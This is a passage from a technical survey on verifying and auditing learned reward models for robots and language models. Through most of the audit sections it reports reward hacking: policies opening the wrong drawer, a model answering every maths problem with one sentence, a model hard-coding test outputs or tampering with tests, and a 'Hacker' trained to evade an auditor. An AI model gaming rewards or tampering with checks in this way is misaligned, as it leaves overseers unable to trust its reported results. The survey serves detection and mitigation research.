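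*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) is closer to this topic in name. It uses the proof checker Lean to show that reward models of a particular form satisfy axioms of rational preference, such as transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). Any model that gives each outcome one number passes this test, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. This includes a model that rates an open upper drawer as highly as an open middle drawer.

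The closest thing to a verified progress score may come from aircraft maintenance. One of the competition's benchmarks contains networks that estimate a mechanical part's remaining useful life from sensor readings, which is similar to 1 − p if p measures wear. The verifier has to check that the estimate moves in the right direction when certain readings shift by 5% to 20%. These networks have up to 262,000 parameters and 800 inputs. However, the check covers only input shifts around chosen data points and doesn't model how the part wears.

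### Scoring the simulator's state

The simplest approach is to compute p from a simulator's state instead of camera images. A program can read the positions of the drawers and the gripper directly, so p can be a small network or a formula over those variables. The competition's safety-certificate benchmark shows that this kind of verification is feasible for nine standard control tasks. It combines the certificate, the dynamics and the policy into one network, and the verifier checks the conditions across the whole bounded state space.

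Such a proof covers the score only under the simulator's equations, which may not exactly match the real robot or even the textbook system. The Lyapunov benchmark replaces a quadrotor's equations with a shallow network trained to imitate the quadrotor, because verifiers handle the network more easily. A drawer task would be even harder to verify, since forces change abruptly when the gripper touches or loses the handle.

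The proof also doesn't cover a vision-language model that scores the same task from images. The real robot would need sensors that supply the variables used in the proof, like the extra camera and red tape in the earlier drawer experiment. With those sensors, a designer may not need the vision-language model as a reward.

In *Progress Predicts Policy*, Zhong and Lee (2026) compress two camera images into 384 numbers and train a small network to score progress from them. A second network predicts how those numbers change after each command. With an explicit score and explicit dynamics, one could at least write down the control Lyapunov condition. But 384 dimensions is far more than the verified systems have, and most points in that space correspond to no physical scene.

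Zhong and Lee's experiments also suggest that a command can raise the predicted score without advancing the task, so a proof that the score rises might not establish real progress. Models trained only on progress labels ranked the states in the demonstrations almost perfectly, but the direction in which their scores rose fastest agreed only weakly with the expert's commands. The labels specify the score only at states the expert visited, so many functions can fit them and still differ elsewhere. When Zhong and Lee searched for the command with the highest predicted score, the robot almost never succeeded.

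### Adding a model of the camera

A more direct approach adds a model of the camera, which maps the state to the image the network receives. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trained a generator to produce camera images for an aircraft taxiing down a runway, given the aircraft's state and some random numbers. The generator and the controller together form one network with only a few inputs, which existing verifiers can analyse. The paper proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states, for all the images the generator can produce.

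The generator's random numbers are a problem because nobody can say which range of them corresponds to real conditions. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops them, so each state produces one image. This made the bounds on how well the system met its requirement 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The paper also trains the generator to produce images that lead the controller to the same action as the real ones, even if unimportant background pixels differ. For a progress model, the generated images would need to get the same score as the real ones.

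With one image per state, though, the proof covers only one kind of lighting. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the random numbers with physical quantities such as brightness, each with a stated range. Their main test is a car that must brake before it hits an obstacle. The state consists of distance and speed, and the images are 32 × 32 pixels. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. With an older greyscale generator, their procedure took 1,043 GPU-hours to prove 6,536 cells safe and find a crash in each of the other 3,464. With their own colour generator, it had reached a result for just over 80% of the cells after 550 GPU-hours.

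Scaling this up to the drawer task looks hopeless for now. Dividing six joint angles and a drawer position into 100 parts each gives 10¹⁴ cells, ten billion times as many as in the braking proof, and the vision network would also be far larger. Checking a decrease condition would take less computation because it covers only one step, while the braking proof covered many. Splitting cells only where necessary would reduce the computation further, but these reductions would have to offset both increases.

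The type of network also affects how much can be verified. In 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells when a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters estimated distance from the image, but only 10 when an attention network with 1.73 million parameters did. Vision-language models also consist largely of attention layers. But the attention network's average error was 0.17 metres, less than half the convolutional network's 0.38, so replacing a good estimator with an easily verified one can reduce accuracy.

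All these proofs are about the generator that replaces the camera. Akinwande and colleagues test their generator on held-out simulated images and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera.

Geometry can replace some of that trust. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scene made of coloured, partly transparent blobs, which software can reconstruct from photographs. For a range of camera positions, the program calculates lower and upper bounds on the colour of every pixel. This is hard when blobs might hide one another. If several colours could be in front, naive bounds add them all up and the pixel may come out white, so the program works out which blob in each pair could hide the other. It handled scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. The bounds are proved for the reconstructed scene, which may still differ from the real one, and a verifier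 would then have to use them to bound the progress model's output.

*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) works in the opposite direction, from an image to a set of camera poses guaranteed to contain the true one. In one test, each estimate took about 2.8 seconds after 1.9 hours of preparation. A small, verified progress model could then take the set of poses as input instead of the image. This approach suits a known target such as a runway marking better than a cluttered kitchen.

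### Distilling the model into a small one

Engineers can also train a small network q to approximate the large model's score p from the physical state, and verify q instead. Suppose q and p never differ by more than ε. If 1 − q falls by at least m over some stretch, then 1 − p falls by at least m − 2ε, because q may be off by ε at each end of the stretch. So m must be greater than 2ε for the proof to show that 1 − p also falls.

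A frame-by-frame condition is demanding because progress changes by only about 0.0017 per frame in the bottle-scanning episodes described earlier, so ε must be below about 0.0009. With ε = 0.03, the proof could only cover moments at least 35 frames apart.

A delta model's errors can also add up around a loop. If each predicted change is within ε of the change in q, a lap of L steps might earn up to Lε, and the robot can repeat the lap. Subtracting ε from the reward at every step prevents any lap from earning a positive total, since each step then earns at most the change in q, which sums to zero over a lap. But with ε = 0.01, the deductions over 580 steps total 5.8, far more than a success reward of 1.

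The remaining problem is to find ε. Proving a value for it would mean comparing the two networks on every possible image, which is the original problem again. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, instead estimate it statistically for controllers. They train several small networks to imitate one that takes images as input, and divide the starting states into regions. In each region, they run both kinds of controller from 60 random starting states and record the largest distance between the two paths from each state. The 58th smallest of these distances then bounds the distance in the next random run with probability at least 95%. This method, conformal prediction, needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Finally, they calculate all the states the small controller can reach and widen that set by the bound.

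On a simulated pendulum, the method verified 79% of the starting cells that were safe, and 99.85% of the cells it labeled safe were safe. On a car that must climb out of a valley, it found 72% of the safe cells, and 97.9% of its verdicts were correct. The results assume that each state produces one image and that someone can record the true state alongside each image during testing.

### Guarantees from sampled runs

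Conformal prediction also works without the small networks. Geng and colleagues tested a purely statistical version on the same data, which found 66% of the safe cells for the pendulum and 47% for the car. Some verifiers in the competition use the same method on networks too large for a proof, where it gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

This approach only needs to run the model, so it works even for a vision-language model with billions of parameters. One could let a robot make 60 attempts, measure the drawer's true position, and use the results to bound how far the score overstates progress in the next attempt. The bound assumes the next attempt comes from the same distribution as the first 60, so it applies only to one fixed policy in one setting.

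Training breaks that assumption. Suppose 1% of attempts reach a state with a wrongly high score. The chance that sixty attempts all miss it is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, and a 95% bound allows errors that rare anyway. Training would steer the policy towards that state because of its high score.

A designer could recalculate the bound as the policy changes. The drawer experiment had 126 attempts in each of its 40 rounds, enough to calculate a new bound every round if someone measured the drawer. But each bound would apply only to the policy used in that round, before the next update. At 95% confidence, about two of the 40 bounds could also be expected to fail.

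### Reducing the task to steps

A task with ten steps, each complete or not, has only 1,024 possible combinations. If each move completes or undoes one step, there are 10,240 transitions, and the graph test for profitable loops would check them almost instantly. The test could prove that the rule for turning completed steps into reward has no such loop, as would be the case, for instance, if the rule subtracts a step's bonus whenever that step is undone.

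The proof assumes a fixed list of steps, so the model couldn't merge or split them during an attempt. It also assumes that the model correctly identifies which steps are complete. In RoboStep's results, wrongly accepting unfinished steps ruined training. Even reference labels are imperfect. When volunteers reviewed automatically labelled recordings for R²VLM's benchmarks, they kept 93% of those from a simulator but only 74% of those from real life.

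R²VLM's training data addresses the wrong-drawer problem. Some videos are paired with a false instruction that matches only the early steps, and the progress label stops rising once the video diverges from the instruction. This may help the model recognize the mismatch, but it doesn't prove that the model will.

Some methods learn a task's steps from experience as a reward machine, which is a diagram of task stages with a reward on each transition. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) warns that learned reward machines become too large to verify. It suggests constructing rewards from a formal specification instead, so that training and verification use the same definition of the task.

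### Searching for counterexamples only

A search over physical states in a simulator may find a counterexample even if it could never complete a proof. For each state, the simulator renders an image, the full vision-language model scores it, and a program compares the score with the true position of the drawers. This method doesn't require a smaller approximation of the model or a formula for the camera.

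A single run can show that the model gives a high score while the middle drawer is shut, or that the rewards around a loop add up to more than zero. Proving a false peak is harder because it requires showing that no action raises the score, and a search can try only some actions.

In the braking test, simple random sampling found most of the failures and took the least computation of any part of the procedure. The state had only two variables, so the sampling could be dense. Rare errors are easier to miss in a larger space. The verifier competition includes a benchmark with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard gradient-based searches, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a score is sound.

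Searching over states also reduces the number of inputs to vary. SobolBox, a search tool in the competition, treats a network as a black box and can vary at most 21,201 inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but a drawer scene may need only a dozen physical variables, plus a few for the lighting.

Checking a reported counterexample is much easier than finding it. Ladner and colleagues run the network again on each reported input, which must meet the stated limits exactly. If the output counts as a violation only when an error of up to 0.0001 is allowed, they don't let it overturn another tool's proof, since rounding might explain it. Rounding might also explain a loop that seems to raise the score by a few hundred-thousandths per lap. If the error is larger, an engineer can put the real drawers in the position the search found, take a picture and see whether the score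 is still wrong.

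## How reward models are audited by experiment

Engineers can test a reward model even when they can't prove anything about it. To audit one, they run it on chosen data, or train a policy on its scores, and compare the results with the truth. The table lists four kinds of audit in rough order of strength.

| Audit | Procedure | Cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled videos | Score recorded attempts and compare the scores with human labels | The labels, plus one scoring per video | Errors are small on average for attempts like the recorded ones |
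| Failures and altered instructions | Score chosen failures, or good videos with the wrong instruction | About the same, plus the work of making the cases | The model handles the mistakes that somebody thought of |
| Search against a frozen model | Let an optimizer look for inputs with undeservedly high scores | Many queries, and often access to the model's internals | This optimizer found no exploit among the inputs it could construct |
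| Training a policy | Train on the reward and measure true outcomes separately | Several full training runs, plus an independent measurement | These runs did not exploit the reward in any way the measurement can detect |

### Accuracy on labelled videos

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, built a reward model and a benchmark for testing such models. The model, RoboReward, scores a video of a whole attempt from 1 (nothing relevant to the goal has changed) to 5 (the final state meets every requirement). Public robot recordings mostly show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure. They changed the instructions paired with some videos, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as failing to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. The training set has 45,072 examples, including some real failures. People checked the label on each of the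 benchmark's 2,831 examples.

The 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward was off by 0.665 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model from August 2025, was off by 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.906. Errors differed greatly between robots. On videos of one two-armed robot, RoboReward's error was 1.394. Without the manufactured failures, the error of the 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

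Lee and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how well policies learn from it. They trained policies in simulation on reward models of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and success rate. On a physical robot, training with RoboReward raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with a person. With the less accurate Gemini model, success reached only 45% on the drawer and 10% on the toy. Each figure comes from 20 trials, but the ordering matches the benchmark's.

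So accuracy is a reasonable way to choose between reward models, but it does little to predict the particular mistake a policy will learn to exploit. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports such a mistake in the smaller RoboReward model. While a robot was learning to put a bowl on a table, RoboReward frequently gave the maximum score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. The program used the same score to detect success, so it ended those attempts early and reinforced them. The robot's success rate still rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, but it reached 85% with Robometer, the paper's own model.

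Robometer was trained on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. Successful demonstrations have progress labels based on elapsed time. Many failures have no progress labels, so the model also learns to predict which of two videos better carries out an instruction. For some pairs, the researchers used videos of two different tasks and labeled the one that didn't match the instruction as having 0 progress throughout.

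Robometer and two RoboReward models were tested on 976 new recordings. Kendall's τ measured how well each model's final scores ordered failures, partial successes and successes at the same task. A τ of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 means as many pairs are wrong as right. Robometer got 0.64, and the RoboReward models got 0.50 and 0.47. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels got 0.31, although its value-order correlation was 0.93, almost the same as the full model's 0.94.

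### Failures and altered instructions

Changing the instruction tests whether a reward model has learned the task or only what success usually looks like. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to score each video in a set of different tasks against every instruction in the set, and it gave clearly higher scores to the matching pairs. However, the same model failed to distinguish the middle drawer from the upper one.

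The result of an audit depends on which wrong instruction the auditor picks. Luo and colleagues rescored recordings in which the robot had correctly opened the middle drawer. Robometer's average score was 0.679 with the original instruction, 0.012 with "pick up the cup", and 0.747 with "open the top drawer". An auditor who tried only "pick up the cup" would have concluded that Robometer follows instructions.

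Process reward models for language have similarly uneven weaknesses. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in mathematics questions but not the solutions, so the solutions no longer answered the questions. Scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell by 0.85 on average, and scores from a Skywork model of the same size fell by only 0.45. Inserting an unfounded assumption into a solution lowered scores by 0.78 with the Qwen model and 0.15 with the Skywork model. Harmless rephrasing changed the average score by 0.02 or less, so neither model was very sensitive to style in this test.

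A few demonstrations provide many test cases for a model that only judges whether a task is finished. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues cut each demonstration at every time step in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026). The correct answer is "no" until the task is done and "yes" afterwards. On the simulated task Assemble-Nut, an off-the-shelf vision-language model often answered "yes" when the robot had only picked up the nut. Policies trained on these answers collected more and more reward without completing the task.

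Their method, Demo2Reward, repairs the instruction and leaves the model alone. A second vision-language model looks at the wrong answers and proposes a new wording, and the program keeps the wording if it raises

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

The weight is small because a false "yes" does much more harm than a false "no". But this also favors wordings that reject everything. A wording that always produces "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, while one that accepts every finished clip but also 2% of the unfinished ones scores 0.99. Searches do get stuck on wordings that always produce "no", so the researchers run several and keep the best result. In simulation, policies trained with the new wordings did better than policies trained on other vision-language rewards that also needed few or no examples. But the demonstrations all end in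 success, so the clips can't reveal a "yes" for the wrong object, only a premature one.

### Searching a frozen reward model for exploits

A program can search through more test cases than a person can write. Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to competition problems and searched for 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the average score when appended to all of them. They used the reward model's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens, many of them connectives such as "Therefore", also raised the average score of eight flawed solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924.

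The larger models were much more resistant. On new problems, the tokens found for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model raised its average only from 0.320 to 0.377. With the Qwen model, the average fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

When Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on the Qwen model's scores, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%, although the model had looked safe to train on when judged by this search alone. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This scored well because the Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and that sentence contains no error. The search missed the exploit because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution, which left the flaw in place, while the policy could leave out the solution altogether. Even a powerful optimizer can therefore miss a very simple exploit if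 it is limited to the wrong inputs.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a language model, the Hacker, to write responses that a frozen reward model scores highly. A second network, the Auditor, takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward includes a term in log A, so its reward is higher when it escapes detection, and the Auditor keeps training on the responses that get past it.

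They then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward R × A^γ, where γ sets the severity. With γ = 1, a response with R = 2 and A = 0.1 earns 0.2. (If R were −2, the response would earn −0.2, so the multiplication works as a penalty only when the original reward is positive.)

In one experiment, a model could pass its programming tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests. Llama-3.1-8B did this in 56.9% of cases after ordinary training and in 18.4% after training with the Auditor. The Auditor did not lower its success rate on hidden tests, which was 38.4%, compared with 37.1% after ordinary training. When Beigi and colleagues instead retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses, the rate of gaming was 32.3%. Before any reinforcement learning, the rate was 3.8%, so training made the model cheat more often even with the Auditor. Exploits can also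 spread to other tasks. After training only on programming, the Hacker agreed with users' mistakes more often, although nobody had rewarded it for that.

These searches work on text, which a model can write freely. A robot's camera images have to come from states the robot can reach, so an equivalent search would have to run in a simulator or on the robot, like the search over physical states in the previous section.

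### Training a policy and measuring what it does

The most direct audit is to use the reward for its intended purpose and measure the true outcome independently. It also helps a lot to train a comparison model on the true outcome. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against the small Skywork reward model. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never got past about 4%. They didn't train a comparison model on correct answers, so it is hard to say how much better a language model this size could have done on these problems.

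On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 afterwards. Rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% survived rewording, but it is unlikely to have come mostly from better reasoning, because accuracy was so low.

A policy may also have failed in the same ways before training. To separate old failures from new ones, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the answers whose reward is higher than that of the starting model's answer to the same question, then counts how many of them a separate judge classifies as exploits. In several settings, exploits were more common among these answers than among all answers, which suggests that training favoured them. The models had to answer harmless questions about images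 and refuse risky ones. Adding a keyword-checked reward for mentioning visual evidence raised the smallest model's overall rate of exploits from 25.5% to 27.7%. The judge is a vision-language model, so these figures include its errors.

CriticHack, the drawer experiment described at the start, measures outcomes more reliably and includes a proper comparison. Luo and colleagues read the outcome from the simulator's record of the drawers and repeated each kind of training several times. Robometer training raised success and wrong-drawer failures about equally, while training on true completion raised wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, within the margin of error. RoboReward training had much the same effect as Robometer training, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points.

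The usual checks did not reveal a problem, since success went up and Robometer's overall accuracy looked good. On a second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts whose earlier failures did not involve the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

None of this involved a loop, because in the main experiment the robot received the score only once, at the end of each attempt. A progress score that rose steadily as the upper drawer opened would also contain no loop that the robot could repeat to gain reward.

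This kind of audit requires many attempts. Each run took 5,040, and Luo and colleagues needed several runs per reward to distinguish the effect from chance. If people had to judge every outcome, there would be little reason to use a learned reward.

### What could go wrong in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when it is safe to optimize an imperfect reward at all. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reward used for training, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

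J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Rewards are hackable if some change of policy looks like an improvement but makes things worse, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the training reward leaves out only the kitchen, a plan with a higher training reward cleans at least one more of the other two rooms and loses at most the kitchen, so the true value never falls. If the reward also leaves out the bedroom, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning only the attic gets a higher training reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though its true value is 1 rather than 2.

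Even the safer of these rewards fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. Its average training reward and its true value are both 0.5. A second policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, so its average training reward is 0.4 and its true value is 1.4. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the training reward but lowers the true value.

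Skalse and colleagues prove that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. Restricting the policies to near-optimal ones doesn't help. Potential-based shaping meets the condition because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but a learned judgement of success almost certainly won't match the true ranking exactly.

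Nearly every learned reward fails by this definition, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge is very strict. It counts a bad pair of policies even if no training run would move from one to the other, and they stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. When the set of policies is finite, there are always unhackable rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the set of policies furthest, with a guarantee that covers only a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward.

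*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, shows that a reward model's low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible. For example, a reward model might score 999 of 1,000 recorded attempts correctly but give a 1 to a single failure that deserves 0. Its average error would be 0.001. If a policy can learn to repeat that failure every time, it will get a perfect score without ever succeeding.

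This is compatible with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found. More accurate reward models may usually produce better policies but still occasionally produce a terrible one.

### Predicting which failures will grow

Neither theorem predicts what a particular training run will do. For that, Luo and colleagues use the starting policy's own attempts. Reinforcement learning often rewards a high score while penalizing departures from the starting policy. The ideal solution to that problem multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to

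e^(r/β)

where r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty. When training is weak (β is large), an outcome becomes more common exactly if its average score is above the average of all attempts. It does not have to outscore success.

Suppose a starting policy succeeds in 20% of attempts with a score of 0.9, opens the wrong drawer in 20% with a score of 0.6, and does nothing useful in 60% with a score of 0. The average score is 0.3. If β is set so that every additional 0.3 in score doubles an attempt's weight, successes get a weight of 8, wrong-drawer failures 4 and other failures 1. Out of 100 attempts, the weighted counts are 160, 80 and 60, totaling 300. The last column halves β, which squares the weights.

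| Outcome | Score | Share before training | Share after moderate training | Share after strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 20% | 53% | 77% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.6 | 20% | 27% | 19% |
| Other failure | 0 | 60% | 20% | 4% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common at first, even when they score well below successes, because most of the attempts they replace score 0. They stop becoming more common once the average score exceeds theirs. Robometer, however, scored them nearly as highly as successes, so little kept them from becoming more common.

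If wrong-drawer failures score highest, strong training makes them the most common outcome. Luo and colleagues saw this in a smaller experiment, where training was limited to selecting among 24 fixed patterns of random noise fed to the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

The resulting check takes little work. An engineer runs one batch of attempts with the starting policy, labels the outcomes, scores the attempts, and compares the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the outcomes they could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video if no simulator can do it.

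Deciding which outcome a failure could replace takes some knowledge of the policy. In a second task, a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the red cube. Wrong stacks therefore had to be compared with correct stacks, not with all attempts.

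Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted whether wrong stacks would increase in each of three arrangements. They predicted an increase in the first, where the decoy was nearly the same red as the target and wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average against 0.55 for correct ones. Training with Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase when the same cubes swapped positions or when the decoys were a mixture of near-red and blue. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero in both cases, and success reached 88% and 84%, respectively. Robometer tended to give higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was, so an auditor who tried only one arrangement could have reached the opposite conclusion about the model.

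In nine simulation studies, the check got the direction of the change right every time, and seven of the predictions were made before training. It is less reliable about size. Reweighting the starting policy's drawer attempts predicted an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, but the actual increase averaged 10.2 points across the runs. Reweighting also can't predict behaviour that the starting policy never shows, and the check covers only the categories of failure that someone has labelled. It could have found the policy that answered every mathematics problem with the same sentence only if the starting model sometimes gave that answer and an auditor had counted those answers separately.

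### Removing the wrong object from the score

Once the check has flagged a reward, the engineer has to change it, because training more gently only slows the growth of wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score an attempt would get under an instruction naming the upper drawer. This made matters worse, because Robometer scored correct attempts higher under the wrong instruction than under the right one.

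Editing the scene worked. After each simulated attempt, the program copies the final state and puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started. It then renders the images again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so there is nothing left to reward. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted that these failures would no longer increase.

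Training confirmed this. Success at the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with the true completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most damage, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original score. When the researchers rendered the final state a second time without moving anything back, wrong-object failures increased as before, so the improvement came from the reset.

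A simpler rule, which gives no reward whenever an unnamed object moves, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Re-rendering tolerates such nudges, but it needs a simulator during training and a list of the objects that the instruction names. It would also fail on tasks that require moving an unnamed object. If a robot has to put a cup in a closed cupboard and the instruction doesn't mention the door, the re-rendered image would show the door shut, hiding the cup from the reward model.
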